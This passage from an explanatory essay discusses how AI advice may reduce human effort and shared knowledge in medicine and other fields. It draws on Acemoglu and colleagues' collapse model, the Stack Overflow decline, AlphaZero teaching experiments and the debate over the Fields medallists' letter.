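If effort halves, so that λIe is 1, X drops to 3.14 in the next period, then to 2.93, and settles at 2.70. With no effort at all, it falls towards zero, reaching 0.78 after ten periods. (The model does not specify how many years a period lasts.)

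A doctor gets the general part of a decision right if her error is smaller than a fixed margin. The chance of this is 2Φ(√X) − 1, where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Halving everyone's effort lowers X from 3.58 to 2.70, which reduces the chance only from 94% to 90%. Even if people kept up just 1% of the original effort, the chance would settle at about 49%. A single drop in effort therefore does limited damage, and a complete collapse requires effort to keep falling.

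The damage also depends on the subject. Anatomy hardly changes, so its Σ² might be 0.01 or less. With that value and λIe at 1, doctors would start out right 99.8% of the time and would still be right 97% of the time after ten periods without any effort. Knowledge of infectious disease would decline much sooner because bacteria keep evolving.

### When falling knowledge discourages effort

In the full model, how much effort people choose to make depends on how much general knowledge they already have. A doctor with poor general knowledge gains less from studying her patient, because she is likely to misread what she finds. She therefore makes less effort, which reduces general knowledge further.

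Acemoglu and colleagues show that this spiral can end in a self-sustaining collapse to zero only if the elasticity of effort is greater than 4, meaning that effort falls by more than about 4% when the reward for it falls by 1%.

The number comes from the case where little knowledge is left. Suppose X is already tiny and falls to a quarter of its value. The effort needed to maintain it falls to a sixteenth, because there is less knowledge to go out of date. The chance of getting the general part right falls by half, and so does the reward for effort. With an elasticity of 4, people cut their effort to a sixteenth, which is just enough to maintain X. With an elasticity of 5, they cut it to a thirty-second, and knowledge keeps declining. With an elasticity of 2, they cut it only to a quarter, and knowledge recovers.

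AI matters because it reduces the reward for effort. If AI already supplies most of the facts about a patient, a doctor gains little by working them out herself. The table continues the example, with λIe starting at 2 and AI's effect modeled as a fixed percentage cut in the reward. It shows where X and the chance of getting the general part right would settle.

| Cut in reward | X if elasticity is 1 | Chance | X if elasticity is 5 | Chance |
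|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.58 | 94% | 3.58 | 94% |
| 10% | 3.43 | 94% | 2.59 | 89% |
| 20% | 3.26 | 93% | 1.41 | 77% |
| 25% | 3.17 | 93% | falls towards 0 | falls towards 0% |

(The full model is a little more forgiving, because the less a doctor works out for herself, the more her next bit of effort adds.)

With an elasticity of 5, knowledge declines as the cut grows, then collapses once the cut passes about 24%. Beyond that point, no level of X above zero can be sustained, so X falls to zero wherever it started. In the paper, this happens when AI accuracy passes a threshold. Below the threshold, the outcome depends on the starting point, and better AI makes collapse more likely. In this example, X would fall to zero without AI only if it started below about 0.01, but a 20% cut raises that level to about 0.17.

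If the elasticity is below 4, there is no such trap. A community that starts with any general knowledge will settle at some level above zero, although that level falls as AI improves.

The threshold of 4 depends on how effort turns into public knowledge. The basic model assumes that doubling the effort doubles the knowledge produced. But perhaps new general insights come mostly from the hardest thinking, so that doubling the effort produces four times as much. In that case, an extension of the model implies that a collapse could sustain itself at any elasticity above 2.

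### Why better AI can leave patients worse off

AI can eventually do harm even when effort is much less elastic than this. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and a treatment succeeds only if the doctor gets both the general part and the facts about the patient right. Without AI, she gets the general part right 94% of the time and the patient's facts right 80% of the time, so 75% of treatments succeed.

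If AI raises the figure for the patient's facts to 95%, doctors make less effort. In the long run the general part slips to 89%, but 85% of treatments succeed, so patients are better off. If AI raises the figure for the patient's facts to 99%, the general part falls to 82% and the share of treatments that succeed drops to 81%. At 99.9%, only 68% of treatments succeed.

Each improvement in AI adds less than the one before, because the facts about the patient are already nearly always right. But each one still removes much of the remaining reward for effort, and losing general knowledge does more harm when there is less of it. These figures leave out the effort that doctors save, which is a benefit in the model. Even with that benefit included, Acemoglu and colleagues prove, under a mild technical condition, that long-run welfare peaks at some limited level of AI accuracy and falls beyond it.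 The MIT Stone Center, which issued the paper, calls this level the "sweet spot".

The paper therefore considers limiting AI accuracy, which a regulator could do by adding random noise to the system's recommendations. If general knowledge had already fallen below the tipping point, the regulator would first block the recommendations completely until people had rebuilt that knowledge, then allow them again with their accuracy permanently capped at the best level.

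In medicine, this would mean deliberately giving a doctor less accurate advice about a patient's dose than the AI could provide. The paper understates the harm this would do because it judges policies by average welfare over an endless future. A temporary period has no effect on that average, including the one in which patients go without AI advice. People who hold the opposing view care most about those patients.

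In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a critique of the model, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) think a general cap is politically unworkable, because no company wants to make its own product worse and no country that leads in AI has much interest in an agreement to restrain it. They accept that a single profession might manage something similar, since several professions already regulate how people give advice.

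They prefer the model's other remedy, pooling human knowledge better. In the model, this always helps and doesn't require weakening an AI system. But its protective effect grows slowly. Once pooling is extensive, each tenfold increase raises the accuracy at which collapse becomes certain by only the same amount.

### How far doctors would cut their effort

An elasticity above 4 would be extreme, because it would mean that a doctor whose reward for effort halved would cut her effort by more than 90%. Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure the elasticity in any profession, and Kallel and El Louadi call it the model's "unmeasured linchpin".

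Acemoglu and colleagues themselves suggest that effort to learn may respond less to incentives in medicine. Compulsory years of training set a minimum on what doctors learn, and the difficulty of advanced material limits how much more they learn. Kallel and El Louadi add that doctors have licences and reputations to protect and can be held legally liable for mistakes. If they are right, AI would reduce medicine's general knowledge without destroying it.

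However, it is easier to make trainees spend years in a hospital than to make them figure things out while they are there, which is what effort means in the model. A trainee who takes her diagnoses from a chatbot serves as many years as one who doesn't, even if never-skilling leaves her with much less understanding.

Because AI reaches different workplaces at different times, Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing how much people contribute to shared knowledge before and after it arrives. This would be worth doing, but it would not show directly whether medicine is above or below the threshold of 4. The threshold concerns how effort responds to its reward, while the study would measure how public contributions respond to AI. They acknowledge that these are different quantities.

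Kallel and El Louadi also point out that people have had such fears before, as when Socrates warns in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing will make people forgetful. But they see a difference, because writing stored the results of reasoning while AI can replace the reasoning itself.

Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out people who maintain knowledge for its own sake. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Everyone in the model learns in order to improve their own decisions, and general knowledge is only a by-product. Robbins compares this with research on human evolution. In every population anthropologists have studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still productive, and much of their work helps younger relatives. Senior experts can play a similar part in a profession. They care about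 their apprentices and reputations, so they have reason to maintain knowledge even when AI supplies the answer for each case.

The objection is mathematically sound. If senior experts add a fixed amount of knowledge each period, X can no longer settle at zero. Medicine already employs many such people, including researchers who run trials and specialists who write guidelines. Much of what doctors know comes from them rather than from colleagues' difficult cases.

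A floor above zero may still be low. If senior experts supplied a tenth of the original effort in the example and everyone else stopped, X would settle at 1.32, and doctors would get the general part right 75% of the time. Researchers also depend on what ordinary doctors notice, such as that metformin can hide a cancer on a scan. And because senior experts start as trainees, Robbins's remedy might work for one generation and then run short of experts if today's students never learn to reason through a case.

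### If AI adds to general knowledge

The AI system in the basic model discovers no new diseases or treatments. It also doesn't tell specialists about important general knowledge they have missed, although doctors already use chatbots for this.

A chatbot that tells a doctor about a trial she would never have read helps pool knowledge, which benefits everyone in the model. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore tried a version in which AI pools knowledge better as its advice about patients becomes more accurate. In this version, general knowledge still falls toward zero as accuracy increases without limit, unless pooling improves fast enough to outweigh the lost effort.

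The number of AI systems that pool knowledge may also matter. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed a summary back to them. In the model, systems that specialised in one topic or community reliably helped people learn. Replacing them with a single global system made learning worse on at least one subject. If this applies to medicine, it could be a drawback of most doctors consulting the same chatbot.

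Discovery by AI makes a bigger difference. In another version of the model, more accurate advice about patients still discourages human effort, but AI also adds some general knowledge of its own in every period. Any amount is enough to stop X from settling at zero. If AI added 0.5 in the running example and people added nothing, X would settle at 2.0, and doctors would get the general part right 84% of the time. If AI added 2, it would fully replace what people used to contribute.

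Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to produce new knowledge most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in games and mathematical proofs. Checking a treatment for a lung disease takes a trial that may last years. Kallel and El Louadi reply that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has already added to what all biologists know. They think the model's weakest point is its assumption that AI contributes no new knowledge. That assumption is clearly out of date, but a discovery adds to a profession's shared knowledge only if people can follow and use it.

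In the model, facts about a patient are useless to someone without general knowledge, which is also too pessimistic. A loss of human knowledge need not ruin a decision when AI supplies a complete instruction. For example, a nurse who knew nothing about lung disease could still give the two lung drugs at the dose an AI system recommended, and the patient would benefit.

AI advice could become outdated as the world changes if AI systems learn mainly from what doctors publish and doctors stop finding things out. Kallel and El Louadi call this the most distinctive prediction of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, and suggest that researchers could refute the model by finding that AI advice stays good. That finding would reassure patients, but it would not refute the model, because AI accuracy in the model's equations is a fixed number that does not fall when human knowledge does.

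### Skills that pass from person to person

Pooling works for knowledge that people can write down. An experienced surgeon also has judgement and dexterity that she can't fully put into words, and a trainee learns these by working beside her. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, modelled what happens when AI removes that opportunity to learn.

In Ide's model, trainees do routine work for experts and accept low wages because they learn by watching. When they later become experts, their skills depend on whom they worked with and on any ideas of their own. If machines can do the routine work cheaply, experts need fewer trainees. Output rises immediately, but fewer people learn from the best experts. With moderate automation, the economy still grows, but more slowly. Extensive automation can lead to what Ide calls "learning breakdown", in which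 skills erode and growth stops.

Ide roughly estimates that automating 5% of entry-level work would reduce annual US growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and that automating 30% would reduce it by about 0.35. In the second case, output would be 7% to 12% higher after ten years than without the automation, but 16% to 20% lower after a century. He chose several inputs from earlier research on trade and growth, and left out any new junior jobs or inventions that AI might bring. The figures therefore illustrate how automation could raise output at first but lower it later, and are not a forecast.

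AI that advises trainees can make up for some of the lost teaching, but Ide finds that it may also make them less keen to learn by doing. Automation can improve training if it saves experts so much time that they take on more projects and trainees. For medicine, he mentions only anecdotal evidence that junior surgeons' practical skills have suffered since hospitals adopted robotic systems.

Good journals could protect a profession from the loss that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, but they would do little to stop the one in Ide's model. Hospitals have much of the control over that second loss, since they decide whether a trainee stands beside a senior surgeon.

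### What happened on Stack Overflow

The best evidence that AI reduces what people share comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about a quarter relative to those sites.

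The fall continued, according to *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which examined more than two million questions about 30 programming languages. By November 2025, the number of questions was about 80% below what the earlier trend implied. Basic questions fell from about 33% to 7% of those about Python, a popular language, while advanced questions rose from about 15% to 54%. The decline was steeper for languages that people had already discussed heavily, which AI systems had probably learned best.

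The number of advanced questions may have fallen even though their share has grown. Han and colleagues conclude that AI has eroded easy knowledge first, while harder knowledge persists. But if Python followed the overall trend, only 20 of every 100 questions once expected now appear. About 11 of those 20 are advanced, compared with about 15 of the original 100.

Fewer questions doesn't necessarily mean that programmers know less. The site probably already had answers to many beginners' questions, and those answers are still there. Kallel and El Louadi also note that people may now do the same reasoning in private chats or on company websites, where researchers cannot see it. In the model, though, that would still count as a loss if others could no longer learn from it.

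Some of the problems on such sites have causes other than AI. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) examines a smaller site for programmers who work with the Ethereum blockchain. Questions there fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer rose from about three hours to almost thirteen. But the most established users, who wrote 53.5% of the accepted answers in 2020, wrote only 10.9% of them in 2022, so the site had lost most of its experts' help before chatbots could have driven them away.

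Other communities have held up better. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared 26 advice communities with 90 hobby communities, whose members had less reason to turn to AI. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by about 5% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. The study also found no decline by 2024 and 2025, although changes to Google's search results make that comparison less reliable. There were too few AI-written posts to hide a large fall.

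They report that *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) likewise found no decline in Reddit's developer communities. Programmers may have gone to Stack Overflow mainly for answers, which AI can replace, and to Reddit partly for company.

One of the 26 advice communities was r/AskDocs, where members of the public ask medical questions. Of the subjects in these studies, it is the closest to medicine, but Ibrahim and Zaki do not give a separate result for it. Even a separate result would show only whether patients still ask for help, not whether doctors still share what they learn.

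Nobody appears to have measured a decline like Stack Overflow's among doctors. Han and colleagues think licensed professions such as medicine have institutional protection that programming lacks. Doctors also share much of what they learn in conversation, which leaves no public record. Researchers could instead track how many unusual cases doctors publish and how many suspected side effects they report, and compare hospitals that adopted chatbots early with those that adopted them late. They would also have to find out how many of the questions doctors now ask OpenEvidence would once have gone to a colleague, who might have learned something from answering.

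## Discoveries that experts cannot follow

Even if doctors kept every ability they have now, they might struggle to use or build on an AI discovery that no expert could follow, as with the invented lung drugs.

### The legibility problem

In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the computational biologist Matthew Carter warns that scientific knowledge produced by AI could become "incompatible with human understanding". Legibility is how well human experts can follow, check and use what an AI system has found. Carter thinks legibility may fall because AI systems do not need to use human concepts and may record their results in a form that suits other AI systems.

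Doctors sort patients with lung disease by diagnosis. An AI system might instead sort them by a pattern in thousands of blood proteins that appears across all the diagnoses, and find that a drug helps only the patients with that pattern. Researchers could confirm this in a trial without being able to say what those patients had in common.

Scientists have changed their concepts before, as when doctors accepted that microbes cause disease. Carter notes that people took generations to absorb such changes, and fears that AI could bring them about in years or months. He has little evidence that AI systems are developing their own concepts. His example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some agents stopped using English in early 2026, but he admits that most of what they produced was nothing like science.

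He thinks the main danger is that useful discoveries end up "effectively stranded" because nobody can interpret them and put them to use. Metformin, which he also discusses, shows that this claim is too strong. Doctors could use it without agreement on how it works because they knew which patients should take it and at what dose. An AI finding that included those instructions could reach patients in the same way.

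A discovery could also go unused because nobody gets round to testing it. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite research by Chu and Evans showing that when a field publishes many more papers, scholars pay more attention to those that are already well known and are less likely to notice new ideas. The papers in that research were written by people. AI systems could add far more, although they could also help researchers decide which ones to read.

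Carter separates legibility from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how an AI system works inside. Researchers can make progress on either without the other. AlphaFold does calculations that nobody can follow, but any structural biologist can read the protein shape it produces. The reverse was true in 1976, when the mathematicians Appel and Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. People had written the program and understood it, but the proof had too many cases for anyone to take in. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the mathematician William Thurston, who thought the controversy that followed was about people wanting to understand why the theorem was true and had little to do with doubts about the proof.

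Science fiction writers had this idea long before the technology existed. Ted Chiang's *Catching crumbs from the table* (2000), a story in the journal Nature, is written as an editorial published 25 years after anyone last sent the journal original research. In the story, enhanced people called metahumans make all the discoveries and pass them directly from brain to brain. Ordinary scientists try to decipher bad translations of metahuman papers, take metahuman devices apart and study metahuman laboratories from a distance. They have had some success, including with a ten-year-old text on the genetics of matching tissues. Carter, who cites other science fiction, similarly expects human scientists to turn from creating knowledge to excavating it.

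Chiang's scientists live comfortably and have working devices they cannot explain, but the editorial gives them a practical reason to continue their research. Metahumans tend to be unaware of what ordinary people care about, so they may overlook uses of their own discoveries, such as a therapy that would let ordinary people catch up with them. In a milder medical version of this problem, an AI system that searched for drugs to prolong life might pass over one that let patients climb the stairs but didn't help them live longer.

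### What AlphaFold leaves unexplained

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does and which drugs can attach to it. Finding that shape by experiment can be very slow. In 1976, the biologist Daniela Rhodes grew the first crystals of a structure that helps package DNA, and researchers took another 21 years to locate its atoms. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the order of the molecules in its chain. Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, called the result "a billion years of PhD time done in one year", as quoted in Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*.

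AlphaFold does not provide a theory of folding, a few principles from which a biologist could work out why a protein chain takes one shape and not another. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* concludes that AlphaFold "replaces the step where understanding would have happened". That is fair for folding but too harsh for the rest of biology. A biologist who sees a pocket in a predicted shape can guess which molecules would fit into it and test them, so an unexplained prediction can still help people explain something else.

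An experiment with simulated planets shows that an AI system can predict orbits accurately without learning the law of gravity. Keyon Vafa and his colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on millions of orbits that they had calculated from Newton's laws. It learned to predict very accurately where a planet would go next, but when they trained it further to work out the force of gravity on each planet, it produced nonsense. Its answers even implied different laws of gravity for different sets of planets. The Transmitter explains that the network had assembled many rules of thumb that worked for the orbits it was trained on, but that nobody could use to send a rocket to the moon.

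A medical system could have the same weakness. It might predict well how patients respond to the lung drugs at the usual dose, but badly if doctors changed the dose or the disease changed. The experiment does not show that AI cannot find laws, because this network was trained only on orbits. The Transmitter's remark that AI models "have not yet learned to explain" does not fit today's chatbots, which routinely explain things, though not always correctly.

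Narayanan and Kapoor add that good predictions can keep people believing a wrong theory. Astronomers who believed that the planets went round the Earth corrected their errors by adding small circles, called epicycles, to the orbits. This made their predictions about as accurate as those of the first models with the sun at the centre. Accuracy helped to decide between the theories only later, when Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses and predicted the planets' positions much better than either side had. A wrong theory is most likely to last when its predictions are good enough that nobody looks for a better one.

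### Drugs predicted to work for unknown reasons

In November 2026, People's Daily Online's *When AI predicts what works, but not why* reported interviews with three scientists at a forum in Shanghai. Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize in 2013, was untroubled by black boxes because "biology is working with black boxes all the time". Regulators ask for evidence that a drug is safe and effective, but not for a full account of how it works. Levitt thought the priority was to test predictions against reliable data and have other researchers reproduce the findings. London had reached much the same conclusion about medical AI.

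Rhodes, another of the three, agreed that people had often used remedies, such as Chinese herbal medicine, before understanding them. She wanted rigorous trials for every drug, whether a chemist or an AI system had designed it. But she was more careful about what counts as knowledge. She said AlphaFold's output is "still a prediction" and relies on decades of experiments.

Levitt expects that within ten years researchers could test a drug on computer models of 1,000 people before giving it to anyone. He said many drugs work in only about 60% of patients, and that such models might help doctors raise this to 90% by choosing the right patients. Rhodes disagreed, calling the idea science fiction for now. Researchers have tested many drugs mainly on men within a narrow range of ages, so they know too little about how everyone else responds.

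Levitt accepts part of this objection. He told the Shanghai forum that the biggest obstacle was a lack of clinical data, and he does not think simulations can replace trials. Two months earlier, according to the Chinese-language article *Nobel Laureate Michael Levitt* (Ji, 2026), he had said that scientists had good models of proteins but not of patients. These gaps matter most for drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. If a simulation of such a drug was trained only on trials of middle-aged men, researchers have little basis for saying what the drug will do to an 80-year-old woman.

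Ji also reports on a real drug for a disease like the one in the invented case. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company, has enrolled the first patient in a final-stage trial of a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Its co-chief executive, Ren Feng, says this is the first drug to reach this stage after AI both found the target, the part of the body's machinery that the drug acts on, and designed the molecule. The drug is easier to understand than the invented pair because biologists know what it is meant to do and can check whether it does it. Even with a known target, a lot remains uncertain, and Ren said that AI did not yet seem able to predict whether the trial would succeed.

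### Finding a mechanism after the AI has finished

Researchers have already worked backwards from some AI discoveries. One example is P076, an antibacterial peptide (a short chain of the small molecules that make up proteins). *Progress in the Identification and Design of Novel Antimicrobial Peptides* describes how Dong and colleagues designed it. They trained two networks on 3,280 known antimicrobial peptides. One generated new sequences and the other classified sequences as real or generated, which trained the first to produce more realistic ones. A separate AI system then predicted how well each new peptide would stop bacteria from growing.

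According to *Combating Antibacterial Resistance*, the networks produced 104 new peptides, and the second system predicted that 26 of them would work at low concentrations. The researchers tested three in the laboratory, and one of them, P076, was very effective against drug-resistant *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a common cause of hospital infections. It also reduced the number of bacteria in infected mice.

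This process did not specify how P076 would harm a bacterium. To find out, researchers measured how tightly it binds to lipid A, a fatty molecule in the outer membrane of such bacteria. Half of the binding sites were occupied at a concentration of only 56 billionths of a mole per litre, which indicates tight binding, so P076 probably attacks the membrane. Some bacteria resist colistin, an older antibiotic that also binds to lipid A, by altering the lipid. Doctors would therefore have reason to watch for the same change in bacteria exposed to P076.

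Binding is only the first step in a mechanism, and the measurement does not show what happens to the membrane next. The researchers also had a good idea of where to look, because the AI system had designed a new peptide of a familiar kind, and many natural peptides kill bacteria by damaging their membranes.

Halicin was less familiar. AI found it among existing compounds rather than designing it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics* explains that researchers used the network to favour molecules that did not look like known antibiotics, hoping they would work in new ways. To find out how halicin works, researchers kept exposing bacteria to it until some became resistant, then read their DNA. If a mutation protects a bacterium, the mutated gene is probably involved in how the drug harms it. *Safety and efficacy evaluation of halicin as an effective drug* reports that the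 main mutations affected three functions: making proteins, moving substances in and out of the cell, and a chemical reaction called nitroreduction. These results narrowed the search but did not establish how halicin works.

However, antibiotics are an easy case, because bacteria can produce a new generation in under an hour and researchers can kill as many as they need to. Researchers could not use the same method to find out why the lung drugs fail, because that would mean breeding people with resistant lungs.

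### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess players have lived with stronger machines for longer than doctors have, and their experience shows that people can keep improving at something while they fall further behind the machines. Carter writes that today's top grandmasters, who study with chess programs, are stronger than any earlier generation, although they cannot fully understand many of the programs' moves. For some years a person and a computer played better together than either did alone. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers. By 2017 AlphaZero, a system from the AI company DeepMind, had taught itself to play so well that a human partner had nothing to add.

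*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could learn chess ideas that seemed unique to AlphaZero. AlphaZero represents a position as a long list of numbers, and the researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that accompanied particular plans. They kept only patterns that contained something missing from human games and that a second AI system could learn from examples.

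Four grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated three or four of these ideas. Next they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's choice and the continuation it had calculated. Finally they tried new positions based on the same ideas. The paper gives the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of positions:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
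|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

In one position a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which tempted the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then withdrew it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around the opponent's king, which justified a detour that had looked like a waste of time. After seeing the continuation, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and could explain why it worked. He solved none of the four positions based on this idea before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

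The teaching failed for another idea, which involved giving up material to gain space. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move before the lesson missed its move in a new position afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that players give more weight to rules such as keeping the king safe, and that they might need more examples to learn this idea.

The improvement is encouraging, but the experiment was tiny and had no comparison group. The second set of positions may have been easier, or the players may have got used to looking for odd moves. The researchers also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice. Because they had already discarded ideas that another AI system could not learn, the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people cannot learn at all.

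The grandmasters also received no explanation in words. They saw moves and worked out the reasons themselves, which they could do because they had spent their lives studying chess. A beginner shown the same moves would probably have learned very little. If medicine is similar, people will need to understand a good deal of it themselves to learn from AI discoveries.

### Why mathematicians objected

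Mathematicians faced the same problem more suddenly. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration on 11 September 2026 that AI companies were harming the subject by treating its famous problems as benchmarks. According to Howlett (2026), *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, AI had solved one of the biggest of these problems a week earlier. One signatory posted the declaration on his blog as Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they describe solving them as "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

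The medallists said that other mathematicians normally discuss a new proof, simplify it and connect it with what they already know, until a student can learn it from a textbook. They feared that AI would produce true statements faster than people could come to understand them in this way, and that the process by which mathematicians pass on ideas would break down.

More than 7,200 people had signed the Fields medallists' letter by 16 September, but some mathematicians disagreed with it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, and understood that topic much better when he later met it in class. He therefore agrees that people learn from working on problems, whether or not they solve them. He declined to sign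 because some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others want to understand so that they can solve problems, and he did not want to tell the second group that their attitude was wrong. Most doctors would also want to understand so that they can solve problems.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thought the medallists' objections would become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he pointed out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can absorb. He thought it might similarly take many mathematicians working together to interpret what an AI system produces. M. Levent Doğan, who replied separately on the same site,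 agreed that understanding was the point of mathematics, but objected that universities had spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they published, and found it strange to then blame machines for being good at producing results.

Solved problems can drive people away from a field even without AI. As a young man, Thurston proved the most important theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. Other mathematicians then advised students to avoid the subject because he was "cleaning it out", although plenty of interesting questions remained. Thurston later thought few people still understood the field as well as experts had then. Narayanan and Kapoor, who retell the story, say this happened because his results were hard to read and newcomers could expect little credit for what was left. They fear AI could have the same effect in many fields.

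Medicine has some protection against this. A theorem stays solved, but a drug leaves some patients ill and harms others, which gives researchers a reason to keep studying it. Biologists kept studying metformin for decades after it became a standard treatment. They might be slower to study a drug that worked for nearly everyone, and would then know little about it if it began to fail.

### Proofs and patients

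A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, because each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, but it is usually far shorter than the proof. Once the proof passes, the theorem is true everywhere and will stay true, even if nobody understands why.

A computer can check a proof, but researchers have to test a treatment in people. A mathematician who cannot follow a checked proof misses the insight but can still rely on the theorem. But a doctor who cannot explain why a tested treatment works does not know how far the result extends beyond the trial. Chess falls somewhere in between, because nobody can prove that most of AlphaZero's moves are the best ones, but a game ends within hours and an engine can play millions of them.

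Understanding is therefore more useful as a safeguard in medicine than in mathematics, but less valuable for its own sake. Narayanan and Kapoor call pure mathematics an extreme case because its goal is understanding, whereas people mainly want weather forecasts to be right. They think most fields lie somewhere in between. Patients would put medicine close to weather forecasting. For a patient with scarred lungs, understanding the disease is a means to curing it, so the medallists' argument needs further support before it applies to medicine.

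In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that researchers who understand a subject can train new scientists, correct mistakes and find new questions to ask. They cite a study of six fields by Hao and colleagues, which found that papers that used AI tended to address known problems and were less likely to raise new ones. The researchers who chose to use AI may have preferred such problems anyway. *Could AI slow science?* also dates from July 2025, and AI systems have become much more capable since then.

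### Whether AI can explain what it finds

Optimists reply that AI systems can explain discoveries as well as make them. Doğan questioned the assumption that AI systems would get better only at proving theorems. Carter wants scientists to build AI systems designed to explain, a "translation layer" between human and AI science, and archives where people can examine what AI has found. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI could help people understand. They report that mathematicians are more excited about such tools than about automatic theorem provers, but warn that scientists' careers still depend mostly on solving problems.

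Some tools already explain part of a discovery. *The role of artificial intelligence and machine learning* describes a network that helped researchers search more than 12 million compounds and identify which pieces of molecules selectively kill bacteria. This led them to a new class of antibiotics that worked in animals. A chemist who knows which piece matters can keep it and vary the rest of the molecule, but she may still not know what that piece does to a bacterium.

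AI can also help explain how a drug works. *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* describes enterololin, a drug that Catacutan and colleagues found by testing about 11,000 molecules on a gut bacterium linked to inflammatory bowel disease. An AI system predicted that the drug attaches to part of the machinery that carries fatty proteins to the bacterium's outer membrane. The researchers then bred resistant bacteria and found mutations in the genes for that machinery, as the prediction implied. They did not have to trust the AI system's explanation, because they could test it in bacteria.

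An explanation that people cannot easily test may only make them feel that they understand, which Narayanan and Kapoor call an illusion of understanding. The studies of trainees and other workers give mixed evidence on whether explanations help. Correct explanations did not significantly help the medical students in Teng and colleagues' trial, and one of the Finnish accountants rarely read the explanations her program gave. But the two programmers who questioned a chatbot about its code did well on the quiz.

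A better test of an explanation is whether it helps people with cases they have not seen, which Schut and colleagues measured in chess. To do the same for a treatment, researchers could give one group of biologists the trial results for the lung drugs, give another group the same results plus the AI system's explanation, and ask both to predict which patients would stop responding. If the second group did no better, the explanation would have added nothing doctors could use. Nobody appears to have tried this with a real drug.

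Some diseases may also have no explanation short enough for a person to learn. The Transmitter argues that people understand a theory because it compresses many observations into something small enough to keep in mind. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, for instance, described the electrical signal in a nerve with only four variables. If the lung disease depends on thousands of interacting quantities, any account that one person can keep in mind will leave something out.

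A partial account could still be enough for the doctors in the sixth year. Three measurements that predicted most of the failures, for example, would help them a great deal. Biologists could also divide the full account among themselves, like Nguyen's village of mathematicians, although each would have to trust the others about the parts she had not studied.

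## When dependence becomes helplessness

A person with type 1 diabetes will die without insulin and depends on others to make it. She is not helpless, though, because several companies sell it, pharmacies stock it, and many people know how to make it and how to tell whether a batch is bad.

Doctors who use AI discoveries they cannot understand are in a similar position, so it matters what else they can fall back on. The AI system could be unavailable, it could give the same wrong answer everywhere, its owner could restrict it or raise its price, or its aims could differ from the doctors' without anyone being able to tell. Human understanding would help in all four cases, but sometimes a second AI system, written protocols or a stockpile of drugs would work just as well.

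### When the system is unavailable

Hospitals have often lost access to their ordinary computers, and these outages give some idea of what losing an AI system might do. *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, examines 74 ransomware attacks that hit 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment to unlock them. The study uses the records of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to compare the attacked hospitals with others in the same state.

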